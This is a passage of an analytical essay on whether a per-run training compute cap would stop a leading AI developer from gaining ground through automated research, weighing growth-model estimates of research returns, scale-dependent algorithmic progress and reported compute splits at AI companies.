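The calculation assumes that somebody can tell which of the 50 answers is right. Suppose instead that the agent's test accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then only about half of the accepted answers are right, however many tries the agent makes. More inference produces more right answers and proportionally more wrong ones, so the developer needs a better test to raise the share that are right.

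Efficiency research is fairly easy to check because each training run produces a measured loss. If the loss is lower for the same compute, the change worked, at least at that size. But two runs of the same code can end with slightly different losses, so an agent that tries a thousand useless changes will find several that appear to help. Repeating the tests or confirming them at larger scale removes these false discoveries, but uses experiment compute, which is the scarcer input.

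Reproducing a known result is another task with a clear answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must replicate a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later. This ability matters for followers as well as the leader, because followers have to rebuild methods they have heard or read about.

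Research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, is harder to improve by brute force. An agent can write a hundred research plans, but choosing the best one takes the judgement it lacks. Trying all hundred would show which is best, but would require carrying out a hundred research projects. The results of some choices also appear only after months, so agents get few chances to learn from them.

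There are signs that models can acquire some of this judgement. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Such predictions could save a lot of experiment compute. If one proposal in a hundred is good, and screening raises that to three in a hundred among those a company tests, the same number of experiments yields three times as many discoveries. But picking the better of two finished proposals is a much narrower skill than deciding what to work on. The evidence for the measured speed-ups is similarly limited because, as Lorica notes, much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

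### How companies divide their compute

The most direct figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own compute use, published in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13–20 July, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's R&D compute, and safety work about 6%. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that, by a separate measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the R&D work itself.

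Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI did all the labour and ten times the inference meant ten times the labour, the best split would be 55% of R&D compute for running agents and 45% for experiments. With the parallel penalty, agents should get about 38%. Anthropic's 12% is well below both, and the share spent running agents is lower still if that figure includes experiments the agents launched. A likely reason is that people still do much of the research, and their labour doesn't use compute. If so, a company under a cap could devote several times more of its compute to agents as they improve. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier development.

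Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to R&D, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. If R&D takes two-thirds of the total and AI-driven research takes 12% of that, then AI-driven research uses about 8% of the company's compute. The same share of the 100,000 chips in the example would be 8,000.

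But 100,000 chips is a small fleet by current standards. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $1.75 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A leader with a budget of that size could spend 8% of it, or about $4 billion, on automated research, which is more than twice the cost of the whole fleet in the example.

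Public figures for other companies are less detailed. Denain and Wu could not separate spending on experiments from other spending outside final training runs, such as synthetic data and training runs for models that the companies never released. Their figures are also in dollars, and a dollar of research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, because chips sit idle more often during research.

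Dean and Larsen's auditing proposal would fill this gap by making companies log each job's type and chip-hours. Until something like that exists, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

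## Whether efficiency gains feed on themselves when training compute is fixed

A leader that uses inference to do research finds better training methods. It can then train better models under the cap, and those models do the next round of research. This loop could speed up or die down, depending on how quickly good ideas run out. Most of the debate is about an extreme case, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware because AI improves its own methods. Premise 3 requires only that the leader's efficiency keep rising without larger training runs, which could continue for years even if the rise slows.

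### The growth model

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to model productivity in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fit it to several kinds of software. Let *A* be training efficiency and *R* research effort, the amount of work that researchers do in a month. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

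The growth rate is proportional, so if it stays constant, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponents have these meanings:

- *a* measures the returns to parallel effort. If *a* = 1, ten times the effort makes progress ten times as fast. If *a* = 0.6, it makes progress only four times as fast. This is the same kind of penalty as the exponent of 0.5 in the earlier formula for inference, so *R* counts the work before the penalty.
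- *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* = 0.5, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency the same effort produces only about a third of the original growth rate.

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate. Growing effort must then exactly offset growing difficulty, so *a* times the growth rate of *R* equals *b* times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

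*r* = *a*/*b* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

When effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Now let AI do all the research, with effort proportional to efficiency. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Growth accelerates only if *a* is larger than *b*, that is, if *r* exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Progress is slowing if the next doubling takes six papers, which the pair need three months to write, and accelerating if it takes three, which they can write in a month and a half. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the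 one before.

### Three cases under a cap

Suppose a leader's efficiency is tripling every year when a cap takes effect. Its research staff could be a fixed number of people, or AI agents whose effort rises in proportion to efficiency. With AI agents, *r* could be above or below 1. The table sets *a* at 0.6 and uses two values of *b*.

| Researchers | *b* | Growth rate after a tenfold gain, relative to the start | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain |
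|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Fixed human staff | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.6 | 54 |
| AI, *r* = 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, *r* = 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 2.9 | 8.1 |

With a fixed human staff, the growth rate falls as *A*^(−*b*), because the same people face increasingly hard problems. With AI researchers, the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain depends on *r*. If *r* = 1.2, the growth rate is multiplied by 10^0.1, or 1.26, so efficiency that was tripling each year would now quadruple. If *r* = 0.7, the growth rate is multiplied by 10^−0.26, or 0.55, and efficiency rises about 1.8-fold a year.

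For a hundredfold efficiency gain, whether AI does the research matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1, the threshold that the debate focuses on. At *r* = 1, efficiency would triple every year and reach a hundredfold gain in 4.2 years. An *r* of 1.2 would shorten that by less than a year. An *r* of 0.7 would roughly double it, to 8.1 years, but a human staff facing the same difficulty would need 54. A hundredfold gain would give a leader capped at 10^25 FLOP an effective compute of 10^27, so automation could help the leader a great deal even without explosive growth.

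The table also leaves out the jump that comes when AI takes over the work. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that AI able to replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This jump doesn't depend on *r*. If the leader in the last row of the table started out eight times as fast, it would make its hundredfold gain in about a year. Its progress would slow throughout, but would not fall back to the original pace until efficiency had risen about 3,000-fold. A model trained under the cap may not be good enough to replace every researcher.

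Eth and Davidson make a similar point about what they call a "fizzle". If software at first doubles every month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last (they ignore the penalty on parallel work). Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They warn that anyone planning to pause AI at the point of full automation should expect this. If *r* were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 80 days in total. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

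This analysis assumes that all computing hardware is fixed, but under a per-run cap a leader can still buy more chips for inference. Suppose the leader doubles the number of chips running its agents every year, and *r* is 0.7 as in the table. Research effort then grows through both more chips and better models. In the long run, efficiency grows at *a*/(*b* − *a*), or 2.3, times the growth rate of the chips. That is almost a fivefold gain every year for as long as the chips keep doubling and efficiency doesn't reach a limit. Without the feedback from better models, the gain would be about 1.6-fold a year. A leader with *r* below 1 can therefore keep up rapid progress under a training cap by spending more on inference, which it couldn't do under a limit on total hardware.

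The sign of *a* − *b* also determines whether a head start grows by itself. If two companies have equal resources and neither copies the other, the gap between them widens when *r* is above 1 and narrows when it is below 1.

### Cheaper copies and smarter models

All these calculations rest on the strong assumption that doubling training efficiency doubles research effort. Training efficiency describes how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas research effort depends on how many copies the leader can run and how good each one is.

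A more general version lets effort rise as *A*^*m*, where *m* = 1 is the usual assumption. Growth then accelerates only if *m* × *r* exceeds 1. If *m* is 0.5, *r* must exceed 2. An *r* of 1.2 would therefore lead to a slowdown, and after a tenfold gain in *A* the growth rate in the example would fall to 0.63 of its starting value.

A leader can use a gain in training efficiency to train a model as good as its last one with less compute. That model is usually smaller and needs less compute to run, so the leader can run more copies. Or the leader can spend the full permitted training budget on a smarter model. It can also split the gain between these uses, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

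Suppose a new method lets a model half the size do equally well. Each copy then needs half as much compute to run. Under the standard recipe for training, the smaller model also needs only half as much data, so training takes a quarter as much compute. A fourfold gain in training efficiency has then produced only twice as many copies, which makes *m* = 0.5. Eth and Davidson, who give this argument, point out that other methods, such as storing parameters with fewer digits, reduce only the compute needed to run a model. They therefore expect training efficiency and running efficiency to rise at about the same pace. An OpenAI study of image recognition supports this. It found that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to run one halved every 15. That would put *m* close to 1, although language models may differ.

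**Smarter models.** If the leader spends the full budget on a model of the same size as before, it can't run more copies, so any increase in research effort has to come from each copy doing better work. For *m* to equal 1, an agent based on a model with ten times the effective compute would have to do as much research as ten of the old agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make this assumption and call it potentially questionable. The true value of *m* could be lower or higher. Ten agents that all lack research taste may be worth less than one that has it, in which case *m* could be well above 1 at some stages.

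Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed alone would mean 4,000 times as much thinking, giving an *m* of 0.6. For research effort to rise a millionfold as well, the greater capability would have to contribute another factor of 250.

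Eth and Davidson avoid the problem through their choice of units. They count software as having doubled when it improves research as much as running twice as many copies would, so *m* is always 1. But the published estimates of *r* mostly measure training efficiency, so the problem returns when anyone puts those estimates into the equation.

### How researchers have estimated *r*

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. In computer vision, for example, training efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on computer vision and deep learning, and the resulting ratio is 1.45. They also fitted the full growth equation with random noise, and did the same in four other fields.

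| Field | Measure of research effort | Ratio of growth rates | Fuller estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
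| Stockfish, a chess engine | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency over about a decade, and its central estimate is the only one in the table below 1. The fuller method gives an estimate only a third as large as the simple ratio does, so the simple ratio can be badly misleading. But chess engines are not much like language models, and the number of tests per day measures computation more than human work.

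Later estimates draw heavily on the same data. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but only one of the 90% ranges lies wholly above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Eth and Davidson first raise these estimates of *r* to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the data omit most gains from post-training and from new capabilities, each of which might double *r*. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers' computing power grew every year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. The two ranges largely overlap, and *r*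 is probably somewhere near 1 on either estimate.

**Faster past progress implies a higher *r*.** A higher estimate of past efficiency growth doesn't change how many researchers there were, so each doubling of research effort must have produced more. Several estimates of *r* assume that training efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.6 doublings. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay, a personal estimate by its author, is tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. If research effort doubled once a year, *r* would rise from 1.6 to 3.3. The essay describes the correction as several-fold, but the ratio of growth rates gives only a factor of about two. The correction is smaller still if progress sped up only recently, while companies were also putting far more effort into research.

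A correction in the other direction could be just as large. Some of the measured efficiency gain came from using scale-dependent methods in larger and larger training runs. If half of the growth came from larger runs, crediting all of it to researchers doubles the estimate of *r*, and that half would stop under a cap. The Epoch AI essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had believed, though it still gives about a 15% chance that software improves by a factor of 100,000 in one year. Compute for experiments may also be a bottleneck, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite answers depending on which model of research it uses.

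**The speed of any acceleration is even less certain than *r*.** Using averages of *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. An *a* of 1.40 means that ten times as many researchers working in parallel make progress 25 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers usually get in each other's way. The data can't rule it out, because when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of *a* to *b* but not either number separately. The speed of the acceleration, however, depends on the difference between them. With *a* = 0.6 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years and require efficiency to rise a millionfold, instead of less than 400-fold.

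Forecasters were more doubtful than the central estimates of *r* might suggest. METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 generalists with excellent forecasting records how likely the growth of effective compute was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the generalists (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). Conditional on AI beating human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought post-training was the most likely source of a speed-up, and a cap that counts only pretraining would not limit it. However, the sample is tiny, and the survey dates from August 2025, before AI began doing a large share of the research at leading companies.

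### Why the past may be a poor guide

**The data are thin.** For four of the five fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the growth of efficiency over the whole period, which isn't enough to show whether the growth equation is right. The figure for logic solvers comes from a paper which found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Since hardware doubles in efficiency about every two years, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms did too.

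Even a long data series may contain little information. Annual data on productivity and research in the United States run from 1948 to 2014, but the two rose so closely together that the 66 observations provide about as much information as three would for telling *a* from *b*. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

**Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort.** Many people at leading companies publish little, and a paper's authors may contribute very unequally. The count also depends on the field chosen. A narrow field that starts with a few dozen people can grow very fast, which makes *r* look low, while a broader field that supplied many of the ideas may have grown more slowly. If the true research effort in computer vision doubled half as often as the number of authors did, *r* would be 2.9 instead of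 1.45.

Automated researchers also differ from the people in the data. Copies of one model can share everything they learn, so they may waste less effort than a group of people, but they may also have the same blind spots and try the same ideas. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the growth equation mainly against growth of a few percent a year. An automated company could increase its research effort a hundredfold in months, which is far outside that range. AI companies have better figures because they know how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this breakdown.

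**Efficiency has a ceiling.** As a leader approaches the limit of what 10^25 FLOP can yield, *r* must fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research. In their model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. With their median *r* of 1.2 and a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away, *r* drops below 1 once efficiency has risen about 46-fold. The acceleration would end there, although most of the possible progress would remain.

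A low cap probably leaves less room for further efficiency gains once AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI with this ability takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, so AI training would have to improve by four orders of magnitude to become as efficient as human learning. A leader that reached the same ability under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would already have made three of those four orders of magnitude of improvement. By the same reasoning, it would have 3 to 13 orders of magnitude left to gain. Most of that range lies beyond human efficiency, where there is no benchmark and the numbers are guesswork.

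**People may keep some of the work.** Suppose AI accounts for a share *s* of research effort, and better AI can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If effort rises as *A*^*s*, growth accelerates only if *s* × *r* exceeds 1. With *r* = 1.2, AI would have to account for more than 83% of the effort. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of work that Claude leads is not quite the same quantity, but it is far below 83%.

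The constraint is tighter if nothing can replace the human part. Suppose people must do 5% of the tasks, and every project needs those tasks. The company can move all its researchers onto them, giving them 20 times as much attention, so research goes at most 20 times as fast, however many agents the company runs. After that one-time gain, growth declines as *A*^(−*b*), as it does with a fixed human staff.

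AI's share of the work will not stay fixed, though. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation that spreads quickly enough produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks, although that model also automates hardware research. Under a training cap, the last tasks could take a long time to automate, because developers have usually overcome a model's weaknesses partly by training a larger one, and a capped leader would have to rely on better methods alone.

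**Training takes less time under a cap.** Chan and colleagues think long training runs are probably the most important slow step in the loop, since a frontier run can take three months or more. Without a cap, a developer has to choose between making its next model more powerful and finishing it sooner. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that retraining would make the path from full automation to superhuman AI up to three times as long. A leader with 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, and the cap stops later runs from growing. The leader could put a new method into its best model within a week and start using that model as a researcher soon after.

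## Whether finding better algorithms requires larger training runs

Premise 3 is that efficiency keeps rising without larger training runs. In the past, efficiency and the size of training runs grew together. If better methods depend on larger runs, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, and the leader would have little means of pulling ahead.

Algorithmic progress could depend on larger training runs in two ways. Known methods might become more valuable as runs grow, in which case part of what looks like invention is really the effect of more compute. Or researchers might need large experiments to find new methods.

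### Methods that pay off more in larger runs

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and its benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. At 10^25 FLOP, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16. A developer whose runs grow fivefold a year would see its training efficiency rise about 1.6-fold a year from this method alone, even if its researchers found nothing else. Once a cap stops the growth at 10^25 FLOP, the factor stays at 16 and this measured progress drops to zero.

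The main evidence that much past progress was of this kind comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and the team tried to work out which inventions account for this.

It began with a small modern Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. For each version it measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the components saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, but the measured difference was 7.9 times. Published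 estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the model for each token bring the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match a better Transformer trained with very roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A Transformer without the post-2017 refinements improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements helped about equally at every size.

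Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of it comes from the Transformer and a correction to how developers divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. A 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase model size and training data equally.

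| Change | Extrapolated gain in 2023 | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| 2020 recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything that works equally well at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept rising without anyone improving the Transformer. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same method of activating only part of the model becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same series shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. Under a cap on training compute, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would stop rising too.

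The team concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. It estimates that changes that work equally well at every scale contributed only a 2.6-fold improvement over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

A cap stops a scale-dependent method's benefit from growing, but developers keep the benefit it gives at the cap. If a limit of 10^17 FLOP had applied in 2017, a Transformer trained at that limit would still have matched an LSTM trained with more than thirty times the compute. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred million times higher, so another invention of this kind could bring a large benefit immediately. This makes 9% a year a poor forecast of progress under a cap, which might come in occasional jumps with little happening in between.

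Scale-dependence also affects the gap between developers. The MIT team points out that companies with larger budgets have gained more from the same inventions than small developers. Under a cap, everyone who can afford the largest permitted run trains at the same scale, so this part of the leader's advantage disappears. Lowering the cap would narrow the gap further. In the example above, a leader with the new method is 16 times as efficient as a follower without it at 10^25 FLOP, but only 8 times as efficient at 10^24.

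The study's weak point is its extrapolation. By a common rule for how much text to use, training a model with 29 million parameters takes about 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure is five orders of magnitude larger, and a cap of 10^25 FLOP is eight orders larger. When the team varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25%, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But over five orders of magnitude, an error of that size changes the Transformer's estimated gain by a factor of two or three. Hardly anyone has studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with the Transformer. The estimate for the training recipe assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models, outsiders don't know whether they did.

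The study also stops in 2023 and doesn't test training data or reinforcement learning. Its total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small inventions might explain the gap.

The finding that the small refinements together give less than a tenfold gain is better supported, because the experiments measured it directly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives a similarly low estimate. A leader whose agents find hundreds of minor tweaks should therefore not expect the gains to multiply.

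### What past discoveries cost

An algorithmic improvement that helps mainly in large training runs may still take little compute to find. The best evidence on this is Barnett's survey of 36 pretraining improvements. For each one, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

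All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight P100 chips that together are less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them in 28 hours. The Transformer, which accounts for 72% of the MIT team's extrapolated gain, therefore took about 1/250,000 of the compute of one run at 10^25 FLOP.

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations to develop. Many improvements of this sort are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers can check them without training a whole model, though they may need many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Like other optimizations, it gives a developer more chip time for experiments but does not raise effective compute.

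For the improvements that required training, compute per paper grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trend continues, the median paper will use about 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and pass 10^25 around 2030 or 2031. Even then, a per-run cap might not restrict this research, because these totals include every run in a paper.

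The trend also reflects how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Papers from groups with faster hardware used more operations, as one would expect if researchers tend to use all the compute they have.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because about half of the improvements would have been possible even under very strict limits. But besides failed experiments and later tests at scale, the survey leaves out the earlier work that each invention built on and the methods that closed companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret. Those companies work at the largest scales, so their discoveries may have needed larger experiments. The survey also leaves out post-training. When Barnett wrote, in 2025, post-training generally took much less compute than pretraining, but companies were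 already spending more and more on reinforcement learning.

The survey gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change to how a model rescales its internal numbers, so half of the improvements may not represent half of the progress. A few inventions account for most of the gain, so the effect of a cap depends heavily on which ones it would have prevented. The Transformer would have been possible under a cap set at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s.

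The 2020 training recipe is a better example of why finding better algorithms might require larger runs. It did about as well as the Chinchilla recipe at the sizes that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had tested, and fell well behind only in larger runs. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. The MIT team raises the more worrying possibility that some methods help large models but make small ones worse. A company that screens ideas with small tests, as in the research cycle described earlier, would discard those methods.

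### Whether agents can replace experiments

Automated research could increase the supply of labour much faster than the supply of experiment compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments or by choosing more carefully which ones to run. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. A standard formula is

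research effort = (0.45 × compute^*ρ* + 0.55 × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights come from Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used and which is the special case σ = 1. The table shows what happens if a company adds labour while its experiment compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10x the labour | Effort with 100x the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1x | 41x |
| 1 | 3.5x | 13x |
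| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. They found that each doubling of pay relative to the price of compute went with about six times as much research compute per employee, which gives σ = 2.58.

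They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so that the relevant input is

near-frontier experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* stands for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. Computing operations became cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

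The same data therefore imply that compute is either easy or impossible to replace, depending on whether researchers need a certain number of operations or a certain number of near-frontier tests. Neither answer deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the pay data come from job advertisements.

The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio is constant, the results don't depend on its being a third. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the main input to the second version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong for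 that reason. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI, which put final training runs at less than a tenth of research and development compute, at least suggest that the split is hard to determine.

Even if finding better algorithms requires near-frontier experiments, a per-run cap would make that less of an obstacle. Without a cap, training compute grows several-fold a year, so a company has to expand its research compute just as fast to run the same number of these experiments. With a cap, the largest run stays the same size, so a company can run more of them as it adds chips. A leader that doubles its research compute each year could run eight times as many after three years. If σ is close to zero, adding agents alone would not speed up research, but adding both chips and agents would.

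*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to better algorithms, and lists a shortage of training compute as another possible bottleneck for capabilities. A per-run cap creates a shortage only of training compute.

### Testing at full size

Researchers draw wrong conclusions from small tests mostly because training runs keep growing. A developer that is about to train a model ten times larger than any before it can't try its methods at that size first. Under a cap, the next model takes no more compute than the last one, so the developer can test a method at the scale where it will be used. Developers wouldn't discover methods that help only above the cap, but nobody could legally benefit from those methods.

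A large company could afford these tests. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of rated speed, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, as You estimates it, would have paid for about 700 such runs. The company with 100,000 chips could do 126 a year if it did nothing else, while a follower with 5,000 chips could do about six. If new methods need testing at full size, the actor with the most chips will make most of the discoveries, even though everyone faces the same limit on a single run. The objection would then weaken Premise 3 more for followers than for the leader.

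A lower cap makes testing cheaper. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a full-size test would cost about $1.4 million, and the follower with 5,000 chips could run about 60 a year.

**Gains from better data may depend less on scale.** The MIT team cites a 2024 study in which a new, carefully filtered dataset made training ten times as efficient. The study also found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. A capped developer could make gains like these without a larger run. But data can also change how quickly loss falls as runs grow, so some of the gain may depend on scale.

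**Reinforcement learning has raised capability without better pretraining.** Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article on pacing, gives more examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in about eight months. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

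Reinforcement learning still takes compute, however, and a cap that covers all stages of training would count it. The MIT team leaves open the possibility that its benefits also grow with scale. The team cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but these models need much more inference compute whenever someone uses them. A per-run cap does not restrict that inference.

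*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek reached the frontier of open models with a much smaller run than Meta's, which is hard to explain if progress always requires larger runs. The elevenfold difference is an imperfect measure of training efficiency because DeepSeek used lower-precision arithmetic, which makes chips faster without reducing the number of operations. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures.

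### Anthropic's training runs in 2026

The closest thing to a direct test is a post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. They included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

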